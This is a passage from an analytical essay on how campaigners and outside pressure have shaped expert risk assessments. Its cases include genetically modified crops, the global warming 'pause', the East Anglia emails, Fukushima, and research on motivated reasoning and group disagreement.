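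The 7.5-million-euro trials reduced an uncertainty that was already small. The monarch alarm started from a toxin designed to kill caterpillars, so harm was likely at a high enough dose, and the only question was the dose. Nobody had a comparably good reason to expect NK603 to cause cancer, and Séralini's data did little to provide one. The trials may have been worth the money as reassurance, but Mampuys notes that campaigners and members of the European Parliament have continued to cite Séralini's study.

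### The 90-day rule

Since December 2013, EU law has required companies to feed whole modified food to rodents for 90 days before they can apply to sell it. EFSA already had guidance on such trials, but it was not binding. According to Mampuys, the European Commission and member states turned the guidance into law and added new demands, partly to increase consumers' confidence. Several scientists doubted that a trial would reveal much if it wasn't designed to test for a particular harm.

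GRACE supported the doubters, concluding that feeding trials are useful only when an earlier test has found something suspicious, such as an unexpected change in the plant's chemistry. GMO90+ also found that a 90-day trial without a specific hypothesis has limited value. A trial that measures 100 things in rats will find about five differences by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and researchers then have to decide whether any of them matter.

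GMWatch objected that companies do those earlier tests themselves and always find the modified crop equivalent to the ordinary one, so nothing would ever trigger a feeding trial. That is a good objection to letting companies do the first tests, but the 90-day rule doesn't solve the problem, because companies also provide the feeding trials. An independent laboratory could check the plant's chemistry for much less money and without using rats.

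In January 2017, while G-TwYST and GMO90+ were still running, the Commission kept the rule, citing scientific uncertainty. In 2019 it renewed the authorization of NK603. The movement therefore helped create a permanent testing requirement that the EU's own research found to be of little use.

### Seed contracts, industry ties and a ghostwritten review

Critics have been more successful at exposing who controls the evidence. In February 2009, 26 university entomologists complained to the EPA that purchase contracts for modified seed prohibited research without the seed companies' permission. They wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". They withheld their names because they depended on the companies' cooperation. Most did not oppose the technology, which made their complaint harder to dismiss.

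Miller's example of the ladybirds that died after eating modified corn probably comes from a case that *Nature Biotechnology* reported later that year. University scientists had seen the deaths while testing an experimental corn with the seed company Pioneer, which forbade them to publish. The seed industry responded to the entomologists with new principles that let public researchers study seeds already on sale without asking permission for each experiment. Companies kept control over unreleased seeds, which are the ones regulators have to assess.

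Other researchers counted industry ties in the published literature. In 2011 Johan Diels and colleagues examined 94 studies of the health effects or nutritional value of modified foods. Studies with an author employed by industry were much more likely to favour the product, while industry funding alone made no clear difference. In 2016 Thomas Guillemaud and colleagues looked at 672 papers on how well Bt crops kill pests and how long they keep working. About 40% had ties to industry, and these reached conclusions favourable to the companies 50% more often than the rest.

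Bias could explain these associations, but so could companies dropping their failures early and publishing mostly on products that work. Miguel Sánchez, who worked for the industry association ChileBio, replied in 2015 that more than half of 698 studies on the safety of modified food and feed had no ties to the developers. He concluded that the case for safety does not depend on company research. The tests of how well crops kill pests also provide little evidence about whether the crops are safe to eat.

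The most damaging discovery concerned a 2000 review of glyphosate by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Other authors had been citing the review for years when lawyers for cancer patients suing Monsanto obtained an email about it. In the email, an employee suggested that company staff write a new paper for outside scientists to sign, and recalled handling the 2000 review that way. The email became public in 2017, but the review continued to be cited, and the journal did not retract it until late 2025, after Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes asked it to. The editor said that Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write the review without credit, that the company might have paid the three scientists, and that the conclusions on cancer relied entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies. Bayer, which now owns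 Monsanto, said the acknowledgements had properly disclosed the company's role.

Anyone who had counted the retracted 2000 review as independent confirmation of Monsanto's results had counted the same evidence twice. The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer, however. The International Agency for Research on Cancer called it "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, but the EPA and EFSA disagreed, using a much larger set of studies than the review covered.

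### The National Academies answer their critics

In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies tried to answer the objections directly. It heard 80 speakers, including prominent opponents, and read more than 700 public comments. It published a summary of the comments and showed where the report dealt with them.

Many people had written that modified food was causing the rise of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism, coeliac disease or allergies. The committee compared the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified food since the mid-1990s, with Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no pattern of disease that suggested the food was a cause. The comparison is crude, because diets and diagnoses differ in many other ways, and it could not detect a small effect. The committee also drew on animal studies and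 chemical analyses, and concluded that there was no substantiated evidence that modified foods were less safe than others.

The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had damaged the environment, but it called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. It also confirmed critics' doubts about yields. Bt crops had reduced losses where pests were common, but national figures did not show US yields of corn, cotton or soybeans rising faster than before.

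Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the Academies had not disclosed. The Academies disagreed with their definition of a conflict. A committee biased towards the companies would probably not have rejected one of the companies' main selling points.

### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Many people who think the movement has done great harm cite Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene that the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but the Philippines did not approve planting until 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in April 2024 after farmers' groups and Greenpeace challenged it.

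In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade of delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India alone. This assumes that the rice was ready and that enough people would have eaten it. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue that it wasn't ready. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, so developers produced one with more in 2005. The International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the rice for farmers, said in 2014 that its trial variety yielded less than local ones. Researchers later found that the inserted DNA in one line had disrupted a gene the plant needs to grow properly, and the institute switched to another line.

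Opponents caused some of the delay to Golden Rice. Protesters destroyed a Philippine field trial in 2013, and strict rules made each change of plan slow and expensive. Even a tenth of Wesseler and Zilberman's figure would be a far greater loss than the money spent on rat feeding studies. But that loss would come from policy, because the movement did not change the safety estimate. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States found the rice safe to eat in 2017 and 2018.

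In 2012 Greenpeace exposed a serious fault in a trial of Golden Rice. American and Chinese researchers had fed the rice to children in China without properly telling their parents that it was genetically modified. The journal that published the trial retracted the paper in 2015 on ethical grounds. The paper's main result, that the rice was a good source of vitamin A, may well be right, but it is now much harder to cite.

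### Europe's rules for gene editing

Newer techniques such as CRISPR can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the resulting plants fall under the same law as older modified crops. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a law that would exempt some of these plants from the full safety assessment, including the 90-day feeding trial. To qualify, a plant could have only a limited number of changes, all of which conventional breeding could also have produced. Seed bags would need a label, but food would not. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make known insecticides would stay under the old rules, so a gene-edited equivalent of NK603 or Bt corn would still need full approval. The new rules would apply two years after the law enters into force, in 2028 at the earliest.

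## How experts change their behaviour under attack

Critics of genetically modified crops mostly affected assessments by getting someone to run a new study or disclose an old one. A movement can also affect risk estimates without winning any arguments, if its attacks make experts more cautious or secretive, or drive them out of the field.

### The pause in global warming

A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, made 1998 exceptionally hot. The average surface temperature then rose slowly for about fifteen years, and critics of climate science began to say that global warming had stopped. Scientists rejected the claim, but many started writing about a "pause" or "hiatus". Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes complained in *Hiatus or Bye-atus?* (2015) that even the IPCC's 2013 report had treated the hiatus as an accepted fact.

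A decade can show no warming by chance even when the long-term trend is steady. Suppose the climate warms by 0.18°C every decade, and each year's temperature also varies at random, typically by 0.1°C. A trend line fitted to ten years of data will then show no warming about 5% of the time. Forty years contain 31 overlapping ten-year periods, so on average one or two of them will look flat although the underlying warming never changed. A period that starts in an unusually hot year is more likely to look flat.

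*Seepage* (Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, 2015) uses the pause in global warming as its main example of seepage. The lead author's summary on Shaping Tomorrow's World gives two signs of it: scientists adopt language or assumptions from outside their field or from a few dissenters, and in doing so they depart from their earlier conventions without a good reason. The paper's best evidence is the difference in how scientists treated fast and slow warming. From 1992 to 2007 the planet warmed unusually fast, and scientists treated this as ordinary variation. When warming slowed, they wrote dozens of papers to explain it, and leading journals published special issues.

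The paper suggests three psychological causes. People avoid behaviour that fits a hostile stereotype, so scientists whom critics call alarmists may play down a danger. People also mistake a loud minority for a majority, and they underestimate how much propaganda affects them personally. Psychologists have documented all three elsewhere, but the paper did not measure them in climate scientists. Andrew Dessler, who later organized the critique of the Energy Department's climate report, did say he suspected that attacks on him for his public statements had led him to "water down" what he said.

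Richard Betts of the UK Met Office thought there were more ordinary reasons for the interest in the pause, such as governments' growing need for forecasts a decade ahead. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"* quotes his objections and answers them. The answer is partly convincing, because several papers did open by presenting a short slowdown as a challenge to greenhouse theory, a framing climate scientists would once have considered naive. But Betts also argued more broadly that scientists should study interesting phenomena, a point he repeated in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research claiming 'pause' in global temperature increase never existed* (2018).

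Climate scientists did learn something from that research. In *Global Warming Since 1997 Underestimated by Half* (2013), the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf described how two researchers had used satellite data to fill gaps in a leading temperature record, mainly in the fast-warming Arctic. Filling the gaps raised the estimated trend for 1997 to 2012 from about 0.05 to 0.12°C per decade. *Reconciling controversies about the 'global warming hiatus'* (Medhaug, Stolpe and colleagues, 2017) found that models and observations agreed after accounting for these gaps, natural variability, heat going into the oceans, and changes in the sun and volcanic dust. By then there were nearly 200 papers on the hiatus. Two members of that team wrote in Sonnenseite's *What's left of the warming pause* that "considerable pressure from outside the scientific community" had prompted many interesting projects.

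Not everyone who used the word "slowdown" did so out of timidity. Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016) argued in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* that the slowdown was real. Their co-authors included Michael Mann and Ben Santer, whom critics had attacked more than almost any other climate scientists.

Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that none of the papers on the pause reached a wrong conclusion about the cause of global warming. The slow years did affect one important estimate, the IPCC's likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of that range from 2 to 1.5°C, partly because of recent temperatures, then raised it to 2.5°C in 2021. But an assessor who had never heard of the critics might have made the same change in 2013, since the temperatures were real data.

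### Erring towards the less dramatic estimate

On 3 February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf to serve an environmental agenda, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". A large Arctic hole formed in 2011.

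Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues tell this story in *Climate change prediction* (2013) to support their argument that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared IPCC projections with later measurements. The 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, leaving out any acceleration in the flow of the polar ice sheets because the models could not predict it. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

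Some of the people Brysse and colleagues interviewed blamed outside pressure for scientists' caution. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that industry had vilified Santer over the 1995 report, which attributed warming to human activity, and that this had made later authors more cautious. But Brysse and colleagues doubt that pressure is the main cause. This caution appeared in an international body, not only in the United States, where the attacks were fiercest. Geologists in the 1980s also resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, and no industry was pressing them to. Outside pressure probably adds to scientists' existing caution.

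The record of under-prediction is also less consistent than it looked. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming, and Zeke Hausfather found that most early climate models got the warming about right. Arctic sea ice, one of Brysse and colleagues' examples, was shrinking faster than any model had projected and set a record low in 2012, but *Temporary reprieve* (Frost, 2025) reports that the loss has slowed over the past twenty years. RealClimate (2019) was unconvinced by the whole argument and thought the examples showed a preference for what scientists can calculate over what they can only describe, an explanation that fits the ice-sheet case well.

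Freudenburg and Muselli (2010) looked for the effect of pressure more directly in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*. Their idea came from a history of American forestry. The timber industry and the Forest Service had hired experts to attack any study that called for less logging, while optimistic studies went unchallenged. The accepted estimate of sustainable logging ended up more than twice as high as later research supported. If critics of climate science had a similar effect, new findings should show climate change to be worse than the consensus more often than they show it to be milder.

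Freudenburg and Muselli collected 137 articles about new climate findings from four American newspapers, covering 1998 to 2002 and 2008. In 117 of them the news was worse than scientists had expected, in 15 it was about as expected, and in 5 it was better.

The obvious problem with this evidence is that editors like bad news. If worse and milder findings had been equally common, the newspapers would have had to be about 23 times as likely to report the worse ones to produce the observed ratio. That is a large difference, but a finding that things are slightly less bad is hard to sell as a story. Freudenburg and Muselli chose these newspapers because earlier research had found that they exaggerated doubts about global warming, which should have made the test stricter. But they also say that specialist science reporters wrote most stories about new findings, while the exaggerated doubts appeared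 largely in political coverage.

Counting articles also ignores the size of each revision. Suppose the next study has a 90% chance of raising an estimate by 1 unit and a 10% chance of lowering it by 9. The estimate is unbiased, because the average change is zero, yet nine studies out of ten will find that things are "worse than thought". Even if the consensus was too mild, a count of newspaper articles can't show that critics caused this.

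### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009 someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, which helps compile one of the main global temperature records. Critics said the emails showed scientists faking the evidence for warming. The university commissioned a review by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, who reported in July 2010.

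Russell's team said that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. *Climategate scientists' honesty not in doubt, says review* (Beament, 2010) reports that the team also cleared them of corrupting peer review and the IPCC's work. To test the claim that the unit controlled the evidence, the reviewers downloaded public weather-station data and wrote their own program to analyse it, which took less than two days and gave similar results. *The Independent Climate Change Email Review* (University of East Anglia, 2010) links to their code. But they found that a graph the unit had supplied for the cover of a 1999 report was misleading, because it joined tree-ring and thermometer data without making this clear.

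The reviewers were much more critical of how the unit dealt with outsiders. Inside Climate News' *Hacked Email Scientists Exonerated of Misconduct for a Third Time* (2010) quotes their finding of "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". In 2005 the unit's director, Phil Jones, had asked a critic why he should hand over data to someone who only wanted to find something wrong with it. In later emails he asked colleagues to delete correspondence about an IPCC report. The reviewers found clear incitement to delete emails, but no evidence that anyone had deleted material that had already been requested.

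Critics responded to the refusals with more requests. In July 2009 the university received about sixty in a few days, many of them written from a template. Skeptical Science's *Climategate and the Freedom of Information (FOI) requests* reports that one sender left in the template's instruction to insert the names of about five countries. British law lets a university refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours, so answering sixty could take up to 1,080 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. The Russell review recognized that such campaigns can overwhelm a small research group. But according to Times Higher Education's *Opacity of UEA's actions contributed to Climategate scandal, says Russell report* (2010), it also found that the unit had "helped create the conditions for this campaign" by being unhelpful earlier.

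In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a group critical of climate policy, Montford complained that the inquiries were hurried and not independent enough. The university did set up two of them, and one panel examined papers that the unit had been allowed to suggest. But the temperature record does not depend on the inquiries, because Berkeley Earth and others reproduced it. The secrecy seems to have hidden no important error in the warming trend, but outsiders could not have known that at the time.

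### Japan's safety myth

In Japan, secrecy did hide a danger. Residents near reactors had been suing to cancel operating licences since the 1970s. In 1992 the Supreme Court rejected the best-known suit, over the Ikata plant, but said that courts should judge a plant's safety review by current scientific knowledge, not by what people knew when the government approved it. A company that upgraded a reactor because of new research could therefore give its opponents evidence that the original review had been inadequate. The companies also needed the goodwill of local communities, and had assured them that a serious accident could not happen. People in Japan now call this the "safety myth".

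Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission said in 1992 that severe accidents were practically inconceivable from an engineering point of view, and it left extra precautions to the companies. Under its design guidelines, companies did not have to plan for a long loss of all mains and backup power, because workers could be expected to restore it. In March 2011 the tsunami caused such a loss at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted.

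An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was man-made. It found that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and the safety regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. TEPCO had resisted new safety rules because they would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in possible lawsuits.

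TEPCO largely agreed that October, in its *Fundamental Policy for the Reform of TEPCO Nuclear Power Organization*. The company admitted it had feared that measures against severe accidents would alarm people living near its plants, strengthen the anti-nuclear movement and add to its legal risks. Its fuller reform plan, published in March 2013, described managers' belief that disclosing a risk would lead regulators and residents to demand excessive measures or a long shutdown. So the anti-nuclear movement helped to keep the official risk estimate too low.

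Money also influenced how TEPCO responded to a warning about its Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea and had defences designed for 5.7 metres. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. An earthquake had closed TEPCO's largest plant the year before, and the company was about to report its first annual loss in 28 years. Executives sent the calculation to a civil engineering society for further study. The regulator received the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

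The parliamentary commission mostly blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator served the industry it was supposed to control. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and depended on the companies for expertise. Capture probably best explains why the myth lasted. American reactors also faced determined opponents and constant lawsuits, yet in 1988 the NRC required them to prepare for a complete loss of AC power. Further down the Japanese coast, the owner of the Tokai plant had faced the same national movement and the same regulator as TEPCO, but by 2010 it had raised a sea wall after the local government published a higher tsunami estimate. The wall kept enough pumps working to cool the reactor.

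TEPCO's admission was against its interests, because the company was being sued and its own investigation had said only four months earlier that nobody could have expected such a tsunami. Its account still warrants a little suspicion, since fear of public opinion is a less embarrassing motive than saving money. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives because prosecutors had not shown that they could have foreseen the disaster. The ruling settles their criminal guilt, but a risk assessment can properly include a tsunami estimate that is too uncertain to convict anyone.

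### Bad habits and empty chairs

Biddle, Kidd and Leuschner (2017), in *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt*, argue that some criticism is "epistemically corrupting", meaning that it creates conditions in which people easily develop bad intellectual habits. This extends Biddle and Leuschner's earlier account of harmful dissent to include damage to the experts' character. Jones's emails fit the idea. A scientist who has dealt with many hostile requests may come to treat every request as hostile, including one that would reveal a real mistake.

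Attacks don't fully explain why experts withhold data, though. In 2006 the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reported that they had requested the data from 141 psychology articles, and 73% of the authors had not supplied it after six months. Hardly any of those authors can have been facing an organized campaign.

The evidence that pressure makes researchers avoid subjects is more direct. In 2003 a religious group circulated a list of more than 150 scientists with US government grants, many of whom studied sexual behaviour and HIV, and members of Congress questioned the value of their work. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later interviewed 30 of the scientists and surveyed 82. About half said they now left controversial words out of grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs, some outside universities. A few said the attack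 had made them more determined.

Others stay in the field but stop talking about it publicly. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and 15% had received death threats. Those who reported the most harassment were also the most likely to say it had made them less willing to give interviews. The respondents were volunteers, so the 15% figure may be too high for scientists in general.

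When experts leave a panel, its collective estimate can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five experts put the chance of an accident at 10% and five put it at 30%, for an average of 20%. If attacks on "alarmists" drive away three of the experts who said 30%, the average falls to just under 16%. The remaining experts also agree more, so the panel looks more certain.

### Working out which way the pressure pushed

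An expert deciding whether to publish a warning can make the same two mistakes as a regulator, a false alarm or a miss, but her decision depends on how each would affect her personally. If she expects nine times as much trouble from a false alarm as from a miss, the formula *F*/(*F* + *M*) gives a threshold of 90%, and she will keep quiet about a danger she thinks is 80% likely. Risk-lowering movements usually push estimates down in this way, because they punish false alarms at once, while a miss may not come to light for decades.

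Pressure can also lead experts to overstate risk. In 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, a week after a meeting of experts had reassured residents. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012. The scientists won their appeal two years later, but the case gave every seismologist in Italy a reason to overstate the next risk. The US reactor hearings had a milder effect, since the rules that followed made engineers assume more heat than they expected. Movements that warn of a danger seem to push estimates up when the assessors would be blamed for underestimating it, and down when, as in Japan, the assessors own the technology and fear that any admission will help their opponents.

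The best evidence of such a bias is an estimate that experts wrote down but did not publish, like TEPCO's 15.7 metres. These documents usually come out only after a disaster or a lawsuit, but anonymous surveys can provide some of the same evidence sooner. In 2014 Benjamin Horton and colleagues published a survey of 90 sea-level specialists. Under high emissions, the specialists typically expected a rise of 0.7 to 1.2 metres by 2100, which was higher than the IPCC's range.

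Another sign is a series of revisions all in the same direction, because nobody should be able to predict which way an unbiased estimate will move on average.

| IPCC report | Projected rise by about 2100 with high emissions |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m, without faster ice flow |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m |

The scenarios and starting dates differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the jump after 2007. The jump came when the IPCC began to include faster ice flow, so the earlier estimate had been too cautious, whether because of critics or because the models weren't ready. The increase after 2013 was small. Either most of the bias had gone by then, or the specialists who answered Horton's survey were too pessimistic, and it will take decades of measurements to find out which.

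## Motivated reasoning among advocates, experts and mixed groups

TEPCO's engineers knew their tsunami estimate even while the company withheld it. A dispute does more damage if it changes what people think the evidence shows. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, and psychologists study it mostly by showing the same information to people on opposite political sides. Later experiments mostly failed to reproduce their most famous finding, that people who are good with numbers can be the most polarized. If it were true, it would be a problem for risk assessment, because experts are good with numbers.

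### Are numerate people more partisan?

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) supported this idea with a survey of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. People who favoured social hierarchy and self-reliance gave it 3.15 on average, and people who favoured equality and collective action gave it 7.4. The disagreement was slightly larger among people who knew more science and were better with numbers, though it should have been smaller if ignorance caused it. The same was true of nuclear power. But test scores explained less than 2% of the variation in concern about climate change within either group, and a survey can't show what caused the pattern.

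Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, then ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults. Each person saw a small table of invented results and had to say what it showed. For half of them the table was about a skin cream, and for the other half it was about banning concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* uses this version of the gun problem:

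| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban than of those without one, so the data support the ban. The ban looks harmful at first glance because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of cities with a ban where crime rose. Other participants saw the column headings swapped, which reverses the answer.

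The problem is hard, and 59% of people got it wrong. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on the skin cream version. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% were right about guns. People who scored seven out of nine on the numeracy test were 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't. For people who scored three, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people did the harder calculation mainly when the quick answer was unwelcome. However, the 20-point difference between the two gaps was imprecise, with a margin of error of 16 points.

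Of the independent teams that tried to reproduce the result, one succeeded, six failed and three got mixed results, according to Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. The count depends partly on how failure is defined. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 people on immigration data. They found that people used their number skills less when the evidence went against their politics, but the most numerate people were no more polarized than the rest. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans, even on masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

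Kahan and Peters had blamed failed replications on small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested five political topics on a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed beforehand would be good enough. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their side, but numeracy helped just as much when it didn't. On gun control, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This reversed the original pattern, although chance could explain the reversal.

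Taking sides seems to make people modestly worse at reading data, and there is little reason to think that skill with numbers increases the effect.

### Honest readers can also disagree

Even the 9-point gap might not be entirely due to motivation. A reader's opinion of gun bans has no bearing on what the numbers in the gun table show, but people sensibly recheck their arithmetic when an answer surprises them, as a shopper would if three grocery items came to 900 dollars. Someone who rechecks only surprising answers will make more mistakes on data that contradict her beliefs, even if she has no loyalty to either side.

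Stagnaro and colleagues tested this explanation by asking people what they already believed about the policy. Controlling for those beliefs reduced the advantage of a politically welcome answer only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. This suggests that loyalty has an effect beyond those beliefs, though a short questionnaire can't capture everything a person knows about a subject.

Prior beliefs can have a much larger effect when people must decide whom to trust. Suppose Ruth and Tom both think there is a 50% chance that a solvent is harmful. An environmental group's laboratory reports harm, and an industry laboratory reports none. Ruth thinks the environmental laboratory is right 80% of the time and the industry laboratory 60% of the time. Tom thinks the reverse. By Bayes' rule, Ruth multiplies the odds of harm by 4 and divides them by 1.5, which gives a probability of 73%. Tom multiplies the odds by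 1.5 and divides them by 4, which gives 27%. They disagree only because they trust the laboratories differently, since they started with the same estimate, read the same studies and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

Scientists also judge studies by their conclusions. In an experiment Jonathan Koehler published in 1993, parapsychologists and sceptics gave higher ratings to invented studies of extrasensory perception that agreed with their views. Koehler pointed out that this can be reasonable, because a surprising result is more likely to come from a faulty study. It becomes unreasonable when people would accept a method if they liked the result and reject it if they didn't. One way to test for this is to ask them to approve the method before they know the result.

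### What rival psychologists found together

Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together psychologists who disagreed about which political groups are most reluctant to change their minds. Some thought conservatives were, some thought both sides were equally reluctant, and some thought extremists on either side were. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity but agreed on only one, which was how far people change their beliefs after seeing evidence.

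They then ran two preregistered studies (they recorded their plans in advance) with 6,181 Americans in total. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements, such as "the economy does better under Democratic presidents", from 0 to 100. They then read a short piece of evidence supporting the statements and rated the statements again. Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% of people changed their ratings in the direction of the evidence and 11% to 25% changed them in the opposite direction.

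Liberals moved by 20.4 points on average in the first study and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved a little less, by about 1 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation from the centre. The psychologists agreed on these numbers but disagreed about which view they supported. The difference between liberals and conservatives can be read as evidence that conservatives are more rigid, because it appeared in both studies, or that the sides are equal, because it is close to zero.

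The experiment probably makes people look more open-minded than they are in a real dispute. Some participants may have raised their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Nobody had a job or a reputation at stake either, whereas a campaigner who has spent twenty years warning about reactors has much more to lose by changing her mind.

Professional training may protect experts from motivated reasoning, but perhaps only within their own field. In 2016 Kahan and other colleagues published an experiment with 253 sitting judges. On legal problems that divided the public along political lines, judges with opposing outlooks mostly agreed. But on risks such as climate change, they were about as divided as the public. A reactor engineer's politics may therefore influence her opinion of pesticides but have little effect on her judgement about pumps.

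### Dissenters who mean it

People who reason badly alone can still do well together if they correct one another. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether the critic has to be sincere. She describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants in groups of four used computers to decide how much to pay an injured person. All the real participants favoured a low sum. Some faced a dissenter who argued for a high one, and others faced a devil's advocate who made the same arguments at the experimenter's request. People who faced the dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

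In the second experiment of *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and graded the solutions people proposed to a management problem. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who disagreed with her assigned position and one who agreed with it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions, and even the devil's advocate who agreed with her assigned position had no significant effect.

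The "sincere" dissenter was also following a script, so the effect depended on whether the others thought she meant it. This supports Mill's view that people should hear arguments from those who believe them. But producing more creative solutions doesn't necessarily make a group's estimates more accurate, and reviews of other experiments have found that devil's advocates do improve group decisions.

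Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three to choose the best of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The task had a right answer, but each member had only part of the information, and the best candidate looked mediocre until members combined what they knew.

| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
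|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member of the group started with a wrong answer. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts rather than 54%. But the difference in success rates, 7% versus 26%, is only just statistically significant, and a similar experiment in 1985 found no benefit. The participants also wanted the right answer, and each could win a music voucher if the group found it. Tobacco companies that wanted to delay an answer had no such reason to share what they knew.

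### Wikipedia's mixed teams

Wikipedia provides a better test of people who really disagree. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied more than 200,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) by how much text they had added to liberal and conservative articles. They measured the polarization of each article's team as the variance of its editors' scores. Software rated the quality of the articles on a six-step scale, using features of the text.

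More polarized teams of editors wrote higher-rated articles. An increase of one unit in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19 for politics, 2.1 for social issues and 1.8 or 1.9 for science. But one unit is the difference between a team of identical editors and a team split evenly between the two extremes, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of 0.04 raises the odds by about 12% for politics and 2 or 3% for the other subjects.

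The benefit is therefore real but small for most teams, and mixing may not be the cause. Shi and colleagues controlled for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience, but people who choose to work with opponents may be unusually good collaborators. The software also can't measure whether an article is true.

Wikipedia's discussion pages suggest why the arrangement works. Polarized teams argued at greater length, about fewer topics and with less abuse. They also appealed more often to shared rules, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. Administrators can undo edits, lock pages and ban people. Each subject has only one article, so editors who want to influence it must deal with the other side. Balance also mattered, as editors in a survey described bitter conflicts, often ending in bans, when one person challenged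 a like-minded group.

Rules do little good if one side controls their enforcement. A group of nationalist administrators dominated the Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade and drove out editors who objected. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares it with neighbouring Wikipedias and treats the political divisions among Serbian editors as a strength.

### E-cigarettes and a movement that had been right

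The anti-smoking movement was right about the dangers of cigarettes and had good reason to distrust the companies that made them. E-cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid without burning tobacco, were a test of whether it could recognize a smaller danger, and the movement split over them. In 2015 Public Health England, a government agency, said vaping was about 95% less harmful than smoking. The World Health Organization and many American health groups emphasized the unknown long-term effects and the risk to teenagers.

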